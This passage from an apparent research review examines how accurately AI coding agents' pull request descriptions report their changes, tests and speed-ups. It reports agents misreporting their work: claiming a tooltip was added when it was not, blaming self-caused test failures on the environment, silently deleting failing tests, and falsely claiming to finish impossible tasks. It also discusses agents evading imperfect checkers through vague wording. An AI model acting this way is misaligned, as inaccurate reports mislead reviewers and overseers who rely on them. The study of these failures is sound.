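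Neither route is likely to explain many of Copilot's phantom changes. According to GitHub, the agent could push only to branches it had created when it launched in May 2025, and it normally opened a pull request for the branch at the start. A mix-up between repositories like the one in r6748 is therefore unlikely. GitHub also says the current version ignores comments on merged or closed pull requests, which removes one way a late fix like the one in r4055 could happen. Agents that work on a developer's own computer, with access to several branches and repositories, have more opportunities for both mistakes.

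### Descriptions that went out of date

If a reviewer of the weather program asked the agent to undo a README update, and the agent did so without editing the description, the description would still claim the update, which would now be a phantom change.

Copilot's agent was prone to this problem for almost the whole study period. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) announced on 30 July 2025, the last day of the data, that the agent would now update the title and body as it responded to feedback. The agent had updated the description during its initial work since its launch, so the problem affected changes that reviewers requested afterwards.

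The missing updates are documented, but it is only plausible that they caused many phantom changes. A missing update creates a phantom change only if the agent removes something that the description mentions. Most review requests probably lead to additions or corrections instead, which would leave the description incomplete or slightly wrong. This also requires feedback, and flagged pull requests received less of it. Gong and colleagues counted an average of 0.42 reviews and 0.37 comments on each flagged pull request, compared with 0.74 and 0.64 on the rest.

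Since November 2025, Copilot has been able to follow a project's template for pull request descriptions. This could lead newer descriptions to claim changes that are not in the diff, although no study appears to have checked. If the template includes a line such as "Tests added" and Copilot leaves it in place, the description will claim that tests were added even if none were. Gong and colleagues already advised users to avoid template-based prompts.

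The other feature lets people ask Copilot to change a pull request that a person opened. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot would make these changes in a second pull request, built on top of the first. The first stays the same until its owner merges the second into it. If the owner adds the changes to the first pull request's description before merging, the description will mention changes that are not yet in the diff.

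### Telling an abandoned plan from a false claim

Some phantom changes are false claims about finished work. In case r7024, described by Yang and colleagues, an agent was adding tooltips, the small explanations that appear when a user points at part of a screen. Its report listed "7 locations updated", including a button on a chart. The agent had written the tooltip component and imported it into the chart's file, but had never attached it to the button. No interrupted session or misplaced branch explained the error.

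A researcher would need more than the description and the final diff to tell such cases apart from abandoned plans. Draft status would not help with Copilot, because Microsoft states that all of the agent's pull requests start as drafts, including those it completes. The timeline and the session record would be more useful.

| Evidence | Points to an abandoned plan | Points to a false claim |
|---|---|---|
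| Timeline | "Copilot started work" with no later "Copilot finished work" | "Copilot finished work" appears |
| Wording | Steps still to do, or "[WIP]" | Changes described as complete |
| Last edit to the description | Before the agent did the work | After the session's last commit |
| Session record | The user stopped the session, or it timed out | The agent wrote a final summary without making the edit |

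None of these signs is enough by itself. An agent might mark a step as done in a status message without having done it, and that message would be false even if the user stopped the session a minute later. Conversely, an agent might finish its session but leave the original plan in the pull request body. The wording matters most, because a plan becomes a false claim only when the text presents the planned change as done.

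A researcher could apply the first three tests to those of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests that are still public. If most lack a "Copilot finished work" event, Copilot's 8.7% flag rate mostly reflects abandoned work. Otherwise, the agent was often wrong about what it had done.

The answer would also help predict how common phantom changes are now, because Copilot's workflow has changed. Until March 2026, the agent opened a pull request for every task. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that the agent could work on a branch without opening one. The user can read the diff first and click "Create pull request" when the code is ready, so an unsuccessful task need not leave a public draft.

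According to GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*, requests made through other services, such as Slack and Jira, can still only create a pull request directly. When a user assigns an issue to Copilot on GitHub itself, the agent still opens a draft pull request shortly afterwards.

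## What do descriptions leave out?

Suppose the weather program shows yesterday's forecast just after midnight. A coding agent opens a pull request with the description "Fixes the wrong date in forecasts after midnight." The diff contains that fix, but it also changes the default temperature unit from Celsius to Fahrenheit, adds a new dependency (outside code that the program needs to run) and renames a variable from `d` to `day`.

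Everything in the description is true. Leaving out the renamed variable is reasonable, because no reviewer would act differently if they knew about it. The other two omissions are significant because anyone who never chose a unit will see different numbers after the change, and the project now relies on code that its maintainers didn't write and may not have checked. A workable test is whether a reviewer who knew about a change would have checked something more, asked a question or rejected the change.

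*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which examines agents that do more than their users asked, applies a similar test in an example. An agent fixed a date bug, then reformatted the file, renamed three helper functions, and set a fixed time zone in the project's CI configuration, which affected the whole team. Its summary mentioned all of these changes but left out that it had also deleted two failing tests. The audit treats this undisclosed deletion as the most serious problem, although a reader of the commit list could have noticed it from the message "remove flaky tests".

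Some projects ask for selective descriptions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) is a census of the instruction files that projects write for agents. Of the rules for pull request descriptions, 17.8% required a summary of the change and 9.3% required concision, for example through a length limit.

### Understated scope as a share of mismatches

Understated scope made up 22.0% of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues classified. That share is probably too low, because their formula can't flag a mismatch from an omission alone. The share was much higher for three of the agents and for refactoring tasks. The counts below are the smallest whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

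| Group | Understated scope, as a share of its mismatches | Smallest counts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 52.8% | 19 of 36 |
| OpenAI Codex | 41.9% | 39 of 93 |
| Devin | 41.0% | 16 of 39 |
| Refactoring tasks, all agents | 40.5% | 15 of 37 |

These percentages cover only descriptions that the annotators had already judged partly or wholly wrong, so the first row doesn't mean that half of all Cursor's descriptions leave out something important. That row is also based on few cases. If the counts are 19 of 36, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 68%.

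A high share of understated scope can also mean that an agent makes few mistakes of other kinds. Suppose an agent's only mismatches are 20 significant omissions and 60 phantom changes. Understated scope is then 25% of the total. If the agent stops opening drafts before it has written code, and phantom changes fall to 20, the share rises to 50% although the agent omits as much as before. Phantom changes make up 74% of Copilot's mismatches, so its share of understated scope can't be above 26%, but Copilot may still omit as much as the other agents.

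The figure for refactoring is plausible because a refactoring often changes many parts of the code for one reason. A description such as "Simplifies the download code" may fairly summarize forty small edits, or it may omit one edit that removes a function other programs use.

### Refactoring inside other work

Agents also refactor code while doing something else. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this refactoring with what the commit messages mentioned. They ran RefactoringMiner on 14,998 agent commits from 1,613 Java projects. The program compares the structure of the code before and after a commit and recognises 103 kinds of refactoring, such as renaming a method or moving a class.

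RefactoringMiner found at least one refactoring in 5,789 commits. Horikawa and colleagues then searched the commit messages for 87 words and phrases associated with refactoring, and 1,882 of the messages (33%) contained none of them. The commits with those messages contained 18,801 of the 51,412 refactorings (36.6%).

The paper describes unannounced refactoring as sporadic, but its comparison group includes 9,209 commits with no refactoring. Excluding those commits, the ones that didn't announce their refactoring averaged 10.0 refactorings each, compared with 8.3 for commits that did. A few very large commits could account for the difference.

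The keyword list includes any word starting with "fix", "add" or "chang", so a commit that renames ten methods under the message "Fix crash on slow servers" counts as announced refactoring. The true share of unannounced refactoring is therefore probably higher than 36.6%, but much of it may not be worth announcing. In the commits with announced refactoring, 27.6% of the operations stayed inside a block of code, where they could not affect other parts of the program. Another 52.4% changed names or other features that calling code may depend on. There is no such breakdown for unannounced refactoring.

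These are commit messages, and a pull request description could mention a refactoring that the commit message left out. This is less likely if the agent builds the description from its commit messages. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises agent builders to move beyond that practice and train agents to reason over the full set of changes.

Codex opened 94% of the pull requests that Horikawa and colleagues studied, and other agents may include more or less refactoring. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) counted refactorings in patches that agents wrote to resolve reported issues. The average ranged from 0.26 per patch with the agent framework OpenHands to 1.19 with SWE-agent, and human developers refactored substantially more.

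An agent's description leaves out work added during review unless somebody updates it. Watanabe and colleagues found 214 agent pull requests that had changed during review. Of these, 58 involved refactoring, 33 gained new features and 30 had changes to their build configuration.

### Breaking changes, dependencies and permissions

Nobody appears to have counted how often agents' descriptions mention breaking changes, new dependencies or wider permissions. Several studies have counted the changes themselves, which shows how often there are such changes to mention.

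A breaking change alters a part of a program that other code relies on, for example by removing a function or adding a required input. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in Python pull requests from the curated AIDev subset. The study's tool reconstructed the code as it stood before and after each edit and searched for 17 patterns. It found potential breaking changes in 11.3% of the agent pull requests and 21.18% of the human ones.

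Two people each checked 94 of the tool's detections, and one confirmed 90 while the other confirmed 88. They didn't measure how many breaking changes the tool missed. The detected changes are only potentially breaking, because some of the altered functions may have had no outside users.

For agents, the rate was highest in chores and refactoring, where a reviewer would least expect a breaking change. The tool flagged 9.35% of changed files in chores and 6.72% in refactoring, compared with 2.89% in new features and 2.69% in bug fixes. Refactoring is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so a reviewer who reads "refactors the settings module" has little reason to look for a removed function.

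The two studies of dependencies seem to disagree about how often agents add them. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found 53,277 dependency changes in the 33,596 pull requests of the curated subset. Of these changes, 45% were additions, which is about 24,000, or seven for every ten pull requests. But *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of pull requests added a new library. One reason may be that the first study counted changes and the second counted pull requests, since an agent that sets up a new program can add dozens of dependencies in one pull request. The studies may also differ in which languages and files they cover.

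If the lower figure is closer to a reviewer's experience, new dependencies are rare enough that mentioning each one would take little effort. Reviewers also have reason to want to know about them, because 924 (2.5%) of the 37,574 dependencies that agents added or updated in the benchmark study had a publicly known vulnerability at the time.

Changes to a project's automatic checks can be just as important, since a looser check lets later mistakes through. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that 8,031 agent pull requests, 24% of the curated subset, changed YAML files. Most CI systems use YAML for their settings, but many other programs use it too, so the share that changed CI settings is lower.

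The most recent data is on permissions and comes from *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026). The researchers collected 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, which sets up servers, networks and access rights. A language model labelled the changes, and the researchers corrected its totals using a sample they had labelled by hand.

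An estimated 9.5% of pull requests from "disclosed" agents gave someone or something wider access, compared with 14.2% for "silent" agents and 9.8% for people. A disclosed agent opened the pull request from its own account or left a signature in the pull request's details, while a silent agent left traces only in the commits. The labels refer to authorship, not to whether the description mentioned the wider access. The differences between the groups could be due to chance or labelling errors.

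Agents widened access most often when they added resources to an existing setup, doing so in 24.1% of those pull requests. Someone who reads "adds a storage bucket for logs" may not expect the same diff to let another service read the bucket. The labelling model received the title, description and diff, so a future study could also ask it whether the description mentions the new access.

### Security-relevant edits

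The usual way to find security work in pull requests can't detect work that the descriptions don't mention. Siddiq and colleagues, for example, searched for keywords only in titles and descriptions. If an agent removed a password check and described the change as "simplifies login", the search could easily have missed it.

*Who Said CVE?* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) used a narrower signal, the identifiers that public databases give to known vulnerabilities, such as CVE numbers. The researchers searched for these in pull requests from 2,793 of the AIDev repositories between January and August 2025.

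| Type of account | Mentions | Pull requests | Mentions in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 5,345 | 4,184 | 4,938 |
| People | 2,302 | 1,247 | 971 |
| Coding agents | 90 | 34 | 45 |

The bots are mostly simple programs such as Dependabot, which updates dependencies and links to the relevant security notice. They show that software can routinely disclose the reason for a change when its makers build that into the description. Half of the agents' mentions were in descriptions, and most of the rest were in titles and commit messages, so searching only descriptions would miss some disclosures.

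The agents' low total isn't evidence that they conceal security fixes. The search misses any fix that doesn't mention an identifier, and most of the security work that Siddiq and colleagues found was general hardening, such as better error handling, which often has no identifier. The count also uses accounts to tell agents from humans, so the human total may include mentions by agents that work under developers' names.

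*How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) describes a follow-up planned by the same researchers. They will also search for ordinary security language, such as "unauthorized access". They will then run Semgrep, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, on the code before and after each change. This will help show whether mentions of security correspond to real changes. But they plan to scan only pull requests that mention a vulnerability somewhere. To find undisclosed fixes and weaknesses, they would also need to scan a sample of the others.

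### Why omissions are harder to count than false claims

A description makes a limited number of claims, so a checker can look for phantom changes by searching the diff for each one. To look for omissions, the checker has to go through the diff, which may contain hundreds of edits, and decide which ones the description should have mentioned. Two careful people can both read the code correctly and still disagree about that, because an edit's importance depends on how the code is used. A changed default matters a great deal in a library that thousands of programs use, but hardly at all in a script with one user.

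Vague wording makes omissions harder to identify. If the description of the midnight fix had been "Improves forecast handling", it would contain almost nothing to refute. It might also count as covering the new default unit, since the unit is part of the forecast. Checkers who accept such phrases will find fewer omissions than those who insist on specifics.

Choosing the kinds of change in advance is one way to reduce the judgement involved. A program can detect a new entry in a dependency file or a removed public function, and a reader then only has to decide whether the description mentions it. That would give a reliable count for those kinds of change, but it would miss omissions of any other kind, which might well include the Fahrenheit default.

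### The incentive to say less

This difference in difficulty affects how developers train and evaluate agents. If a scoring system penalises only false claims, an agent can improve its score by claiming less. If each claim has a probability p of being false and each false claim loses the agent one point, a report with n claims loses np points on average. The agent can reduce this loss by being more accurate, which lowers p, or by making fewer claims, which lowers n, and it loses no points if it makes no claims.

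Yang and colleagues make this argument about agents' reports to their users, and write that such a reward "favors omission". They propose comparing three reports of the same work. Their example is the agent that reported adding tooltips in seven places when one of them, a chart button, had none. In invented wording, the three reports could be:

| Version | Report | False claims | Progress reported |
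|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | "Added tooltips in all 7 places." | 1 | Too much |
| Faithful | "Added tooltips in 6 places. The chart button still needs one." | 0 | All of it |
| Over-hedged | "Worked on tooltips. Some may need checking." | 0 | Almost none |

Counting false claims gives the last two the same score. Under the proposal, all three would get the same credit for the task because the code is identical, but a separate reporting score would distinguish between them. The agent would then lose points for leaving out real progress as well as for claiming progress it hadn't made.

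For pull request descriptions, the comparison would need a fourth version that describes the main task specifically and correctly but omits a side effect. "Fixes the wrong date in forecasts after midnight" is neither overstated nor hedged, so it could pass as faithful. To catch the omission, the scorer needs a list of the changes that a complete description should mention. Making that list requires judging which changes are significant, as counting omissions does. Researchers could avoid that judgement by adding a known side change to a diff and checking whether the agent's description mentions it.

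Yang and colleagues have not tested whether training on such scores makes reports more faithful. They warn that an agent trained against an imperfect automatic checker may learn to evade it, and vague wording would be an easy way to do so.

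## Are agents' claims about tests true?

Nobody appears to have measured how often agents' descriptions make false claims about tests. Researchers have instead measured how many agent pull requests contain tests and how much of the changed code those tests run. Together, these results show that a reviewer may learn very little from even a true claim about tests.

### Four claims about tests

A description that ends "Added tests, all passing" can lead a reader to believe four things, and different evidence decides each one.

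| Claim | Evidence that decides it | How it can be true and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent added tests | The diff | The new tests may have little to do with the change |
| The agent ran the tests | The session record | It may have run only some of them, or run them before its last edit |
| The tests passed | The output of the run, or the CI log for the same commit | The tests may never reach the new code |
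| The tests cover the change | A coverage tool, which records the lines that tests run | A test can run a line without checking the result |

A reader can infer the fourth claim from the third even if the agent never writes it. Suppose the weather program already had one test, which downloads a report from a working server, and the agent added six lines of code to `fetch.py`. The old test runs four of them and skips the two that handle a refused connection. "All existing tests pass" would be true even if those two lines were broken.

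The agent's new test runs the other two lines, so the tests now cover the whole change. They still don't cover the slow server that the user reported.

### How often agents include tests

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, searched the curated AIDev subset for pull requests that added or modified at least one test file. The share of these pull requests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

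| Agent | May | June | July | Pull requests in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 31% | 39% | 58% | 9,089 |
| Claude Code | 43% | 49% | 55% | 244 |
| GitHub Copilot | 35% | 42% | 44% | 2,098 |
| Devin | 31% | 29% | 34% | 679 |
| Cursor | 14% | 29% | 23% | 1,029 |

Codex accounts for most of the rise. Devin opened every pull request in the January figure, while Codex opened 69% of those in the July figure. Without Codex, the share would have been 33% in May and 38% in July.

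*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides newer data on pull requests merged by 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Test code changed in 60.1% of the 18,375 pull requests with traces of an agent and in 59.4% of the rest. The increase over earlier figures doesn't prove that agents have kept improving, because the newer data cover only merged pull requests in a single language.

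Haque and colleagues, who identified test files by name, found that 48% of the July pull requests touched no test file. A claim of new tests in any of these would be false, except in a few cases where the test files had unusual names. But the descriptions may not mention tests, and the study did not compare them with the files, so the number of false claims is unknown.

A side finding by Haque and colleagues comes closer to an answer: some pull requests that AIDev labels as test work changed no test files. The label probably reflects the title and body. This happened in 6% of Codex's test-labeled pull requests and 26% of both Copilot's and Devin's. Applying the percentages for all five agents to the task counts in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) gives about 200 of 2,356 pull requests. Haque and colleagues checked a sample of these pull requests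 and found that about a third updated no files. Another third updated only documentation or configuration, which can be genuine test work. The rest were errors in their own search for test files.

So roughly 70 pull requests had the test label but updated nothing. Many may be abandoned drafts, which could also explain why phantom changes were so common among the mismatches Gong and colleagues found in test tasks.

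### How much of the changed code the tests run

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,882 Java and Python pull requests from AIDev. Of the 4,387 that changed code other than tests, 49.6% also changed tests.

They then ran the test suites of the projects they could build, 10 in Java and 34 in Python, on merged pull requests. For each pull request, they calculated diff coverage, c / (c + m), where c is the number of added lines that the tests ran and m is the number they missed. If the agent had changed any tests, they ran the suite again without those changes, and the difference between the two results is what the agent's tests contributed.

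| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Added lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests that changed both code and tests | 64 | 605 |
| Their average coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their average coverage with the agent's test changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 23 (35.9%) | 136 (22.5%) |

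In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the added lines. The claim "all existing tests pass" could be true of all of these pull requests, and almost no mistake in the added lines would make it false. Dipongkor and colleagues therefore warn teams not to treat a passing run as proof that the tests ran the changed code.

The claim "added tests" can be just as uninformative. Of the 469 Python pull requests whose test changes brought no gain in coverage of the agent's added lines, about 350 added new tests, which ran other code instead of the agent's untested lines. That is 58% of all the Python pull requests that changed both code and tests. In Java, the lack of a gain was often harmless, because the old tests already ran every added line in 42.2% of the pull requests.

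Code that handles errors, such as the weather program's retry code, had some of the worst test coverage. Tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 added Python lines classified as catching errors, and 86.0% of the Java lines, though there were only 43 of those.

These figures describe merged pull requests from 2025, in projects that still build. A test that could not start in the researchers' copy of a project would also count as running nothing, which may have lowered the Python figures. Low coverage is not unique to agents. Milanese and colleagues could measure coverage in 95 Java projects and detected no difference between agents and people in how well tests covered changes to the program.

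Coverage is also a weak measure of testing, because a test can run a line and accept any result. To check the result, a test needs an assertion, a statement such as "the temperature equals 20" that makes the test fail if it is false. Banik (2026) argues in *All Smoke, No Alarm* that counting agents' test files overstates how much they verify, because files without explicit assertions run code without checking the result. Agents may do no worse than people here too. Among pull requests that added tests, Milanese and colleagues found that those with traces of an agent included a check on the result more often than the others.

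An agent that misunderstands a task can still write tests with assertions that reflect the same misunderstanding. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 coding requests and graded every answer with hidden tests. The agents tended to rely on their own tests when deciding to submit their work, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. They completed between 66% and 84% of the requests. This is a benchmark, so the failure rate doesn't carry over to public pull requests, but the results suggest that an agent's own passing tests are weak evidence that its code is right.

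### How agents report their testing

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the system message, the standing instructions Codex followed at launch. If a project's instruction file lists checks, Codex must run all of them after its last code change, even for a documentation edit, and try to make sure they pass. A run from before the final edit doesn't meet this requirement, so an agent can't truthfully report it as the required check.

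Under the message's instructions, when a task ends in a pull request, Codex's final response to its user should have a summary section and a testing section. Statements about test results there should carry citations that link to the terminal output of the command Codex ran. The instructions place these citations in the final response, "not the body of the PR message". The developer who started the session can therefore click through to the output, but a maintainer who reads only the pull request may see the same statement with no evidence attached.

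OpenAI also says that Codex tells users about test failures. *Autonomous coding agents* (2025), by a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, includes a log that shows how such a report can go wrong. The task was to make labels such as "client-research" appear as "Client Research". Codex changed the code and added a test, but struggled to run the test suite because it had removed files that the project's package manager needed and had no internet access to reinstall anything. It tried another command, which produced long output, and then logged that the tests had failed "due to case differences".

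That explanation fits a real fault in Codex's change to the capitalisation of labels, but Codex didn't pursue it. It then tried the tests for a different part of the program, blamed missing dependencies and finally logged that the interface tests had failed "due to environment issues". When it created the pull request, two tests were failing because its change had broken them. The developer called the repair trivial. Codex was right that tests had failed, but a reviewer who believed the environment was to blame would have had little reason to investigate the failures.

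OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) says that in early testing, before the launch, Codex often falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that didn't exist. OpenAI then penalized the model in training for producing results inconsistent with its actions. On artificial cases with problems such as missing files, Codex correctly said it couldn't complete the task 15% of the time before this training and 85% after. The remaining 15% is not an error rate for ordinary work, because OpenAI built these cases to be impossible. It also covers claims about whole tasks, not test runs.

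*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) counts an agent's statement that it tested its change as evidence of testing, but acknowledges that the statement may be inaccurate. *VeeReview* warns that a fluent description can also sway a language model that grades the testing.

### What CI results show so far

Researchers have collected public CI results for agent pull requests but did not compare them with the descriptions. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* covers 99,930 runs of GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, on 31,048 pull requests from the curated AIDev subset. About 75% of the runs succeeded. Among pull requests that did not change the CI settings, the success rate was 64% for Codex, 69% for Copilot, 72% for Claude Code, 79% for Cursor and 81% for Devin.

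The remaining quarter of runs can't be treated as the share of "tests pass" claims that are false, because it includes runs that somebody cancelled, and a run may check formatting instead of running tests. There were about three runs per pull request, so some failures may come from an early commit that the agent later repaired. Some descriptions may not have claimed that anything passed.

However, agents sometimes submit code that fails its tests. Ehsani and colleagues read rejected agent pull requests and were able to classify 562 of them. They attributed 99 of those rejections to a failed build or test, but didn't record what the descriptions had said about testing.

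Many of Codex's claims about tests probably had no CI result to support them when the code was merged. Haque and colleagues found that Codex pull requests with test files were open for a median of 0.01 hours, or about half a minute, and that 85% of the closed ones were merged. Many projects need more than half a minute to install their dependencies and run their tests.

### How to measure false claims

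The rate of false test claims in public pull requests is unmeasured. A study could estimate it by collecting descriptions in which the agent says the tests passed and looking up the CI result for the same commit. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) describes collecting check results for 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, so the raw material is available.

The sample should include rejected pull requests, because accepted ones alone would understate how often agents' claims about tests are false. Projects that wait for CI reject many of the pull requests that fail. For example, *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) searched accepted code for existing tests that a commit had broken without editing them, and found none among 1,005 candidates.

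Next, the researchers would have to match each claim to the right job. "All tests pass" covers every test job in the project but not the formatting check, while a description that names one test file covers only that file. Ehsani and colleagues counted all failed checks together, which is too coarse for this purpose.

To check an agent's claims about tests, a study would also need the CI status of the commit the agent was describing. Ehsani and colleagues took the CI status from the last commit in each pull request, but a reviewer may have added that commit after the agent wrote its description. This problem would be small for Codex but large for Devin. Haque and colleagues looked at pull requests that introduced all their test files at the start, and found later edits to those files in 4% of Codex's and 59% of Devin's. For most agents, they defined the initial submission as the code present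 when the pull request opened. Copilot's commits at that point changed no files in 99% of the cases they examined, so for Copilot they used the code present when the agent asked for a review. A new study could take the CI status at these same points and check that nobody had edited the description since.

Flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably on the same code, can make an honest claim look false. Repeating the run addresses this. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* ran each test ten times before and after a change and dropped those with inconsistent results.

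Differences between environments make claims about tests harder to judge. An agent's tests may pass in its own workspace but fail on the project's servers because the two have different versions of the programming language, or because only one has a particular database. The claim "All tests pass" is then true of the agent's workspace, but a reviewer would still be wrong to rely on it. Rebuilding that workspace could distinguish these cases from invented results, if the project's settings for it are public.

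In an invented example, these corrections lower the share of claims that look false from 12% to 3%. Suppose 1,000 descriptions say that all tests pass, and CI reports a failed test for 120 of them. In 30 of those cases a later commit caused the failure, in 10 the test is flaky, and in 50 the tests pass in a copy of the agent's workspace. The remaining 30 claims still look false.

Pull requests from the same projects that make no claim about tests would help show whether the claim is useful. If tests also fail in CI for 12% of those, the sentence "All tests pass" gives a reviewer no information about whether they will pass there. If the figure is 40%, the sentence is useful even though it is sometimes wrong.

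Comparing agents' claims with test results would miss agents that said the tests passed without running them, if the tests did pass. It would also count Codex's pull request at Thoughtworks as honest, because the agent reported a failure and the tests did fail. Finding cases like these requires session records, such as the logs from GitHub's agent in the AgentLogs dataset.

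## Do claimed fixes and speed-ups hold when the code is run?

Agents' claimed speed-ups often don't appear when researchers run the code from before and after the change. In the larger of two studies that did this, 32 of 82 pull requests made the program faster. Nobody appears to have tested claimed bug fixes in public pull requests the same way, so the evidence on bug fixes is indirect.

Suppose an agent adds a cache to the weather program so that it doesn't have to download the same forecast again. The description reads "Caches forecasts, so repeat requests take half the time." If a repeat request turns out to take as long as before, the description is wrong about the effect, though it may have been a reasonable prediction. The statement "I measured repeat requests at half the time" reports a measurement, so it is false if the agent never took one, even if the code turns out to be twice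 as fast.

### What evidence the descriptions offer

Agents now offer support for their performance claims about as often as people do. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Huiyun Peng, Ricardo Calvo and colleagues at Purdue University compared 1,130 performance pull requests from five agents with 1,130 from people. The pull requests date from December 2024 to June 2026 and come from the repositories in the curated AIDev subset.

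Three language models labelled the evidence in each pull request by majority vote. They accepted any explicit support for the claim, including an argument that the new code does less work.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reported some validation | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those, relied mainly on a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of those, relied mainly on reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
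| Of those, gave a performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |

A benchmark is a measurement, such as timing the code before and after the change. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of agents' validated pull requests and 49.4% of people's. A year later the gap had closed, with 60.1% for agents and 58.7% for people.

Peng, Calvo and colleagues did not run the code or repeat any benchmark. They warn that agents may have learned to imitate the form of a benchmark report, including plausible results, and the text of a pull request can't rule that out. In an earlier study, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, Peng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a description that claimed a 7400-fold speed-up with no benchmark code to support it. The agent may have run a benchmark and left it out of the commit, but a reviewer could not repeat it from the pull request.

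A pull request can also describe a speed-up accurately but leave out its drawbacks. Caches and buffers, for example, usually make a program faster by using more memory. Of 96 pull requests of this kind that reported a gain in speed or data access, only 17 reported higher memory use. The share was about the same for agents and people.

Two studies found that agent pull requests put a number on a performance improvement about twice as often as they cite a measurement, so a reviewer who reads "3x faster" can't assume that anybody timed it. In *Below the Stopwatch*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) classified 1,343 agent pull requests that aimed to make Python code faster or lighter. Of these, 31.4% stated the size of the improvement, but only 16.5% cited a benchmark. Another 57.3% offered reasoning alone or no evidence, and most of the remainder cited a test. The figures in *Merged,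 Not Measured*, which covers pull requests from six agents up to October 2025, work out to similar percentages, with about 31% of pull requests containing a numeric claim and 17% a measurement.

These shares are lower than in the Purdue study, where a benchmark was the main evidence in about 37% of all the agent pull requests. Part of the difference may come from the later data. The Purdue researchers also searched comments and code, not just descriptions, and counted a test as a benchmark if it reported timings.

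### Testing the reason as well as the speed

Most performance descriptions give a reason for the speed-up, such as "reads the file once", but timing the program can't show whether that reason is right. Sehgal and colleagues built a system, BELOW, that also records the program's requests to the operating system and its processor activity. If a program used to read a file 2,000 times and now reads it once, the number of read requests should fall sharply.

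BELOW works in five steps:

1. Language models find performance pull requests and extract the mechanism each one claims, such as caching or using less memory.
2. A table links each mechanism to signals that should change if the claim is true. The researchers drew it up before taking any measurements.
3. A build agent, Claude Code, gets the old and new versions running and writes a workload, a small program that exercises the changed code. It sees the code and the diff, but not the title, description or commit messages.
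4. A separate program checks the workload. It must run on both versions without a network and reach at least 80% of the changed lines, or 50% in large pull requests.
5. BELOW runs the old version, the new version and the old version again, in rotation. Each gets ten timing runs, plus further runs to record the signals.

The table of signals includes these pairs. A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file. A page fault occurs when a program tries to use memory that isn't yet ready for it.

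| Claimed mechanism | Signals, at least one of which should change |
|---|---|
| Caching results | Fewer processor instructions or system calls |
| Using less memory | Fewer page faults or memory allocations |
| Loading data only when needed | Fewer files opened or bytes read |
| Less locking | Less time spent waiting for locks |

Hiding the description from the build agent stops it from choosing a workload that suits the claim. But if the change is large, the workload may not run the part that the claim is about.

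The second set of runs on the old version is a control. Both sets use identical code, so any difference between them is noise. That difference was at most 3.5% in the pull requests the researchers kept. They counted a pull request as faster only if the median time fell by at least 5% and every run of the new version was faster than every run of the old one.

Of the 1,343 pull requests, 1,030 claimed a mechanism that BELOW can check, and 949 of those were still available and changed Python code. The researchers randomly selected 150 of the 949. The build agent produced a usable workload for 91 of them. After exclusions, such as for code that was mostly not Python, 82 pull requests from 53 repositories remained.

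| | Faster | No clear change | Slower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal of the claimed mechanism appeared | 28 | 3 | 3 | 34 |
| Signal did not appear | 4 | 25 | 19 | 48 |
| Total | 32 | 28 | 22 | 82 |

The 32 faster pull requests (39%) are an imperfect measure of how many claims were true, because some claims were only about using fewer resources, and a change can save memory without running faster. The 44 pull requests (54%) that showed neither a speed-up nor the expected signal are a better indication of failure. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 43% to 64%, and it should be wider still because up to 15 of the pull requests came from one repository.

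The 34 cases in which the signal appeared support the stated reasons less strongly than they seem to, because many of them depend on the count of processor instructions, which falls with almost any speed-up. Among the faster pull requests, that count fell for 88% of the mechanisms they claimed and for 77% of those they did not. When the processor's counters were excluded, leaving only the record of the operating system's activity, the signal appeared in 20 pull requests instead of 34.

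In 42 of the 82, the workload also produced different output after the change, for example because of new default settings or error messages. Sehgal and colleagues don't report how many descriptions mentioned this. In addition, 21 pull requests clearly worsened at least one measure of resource use, such as memory or processor time.

Code was somewhat more likely to run faster when the speed-up claim was backed by a benchmark (8 of 14 claims) than when it was backed by reasoning (12 of 38). With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

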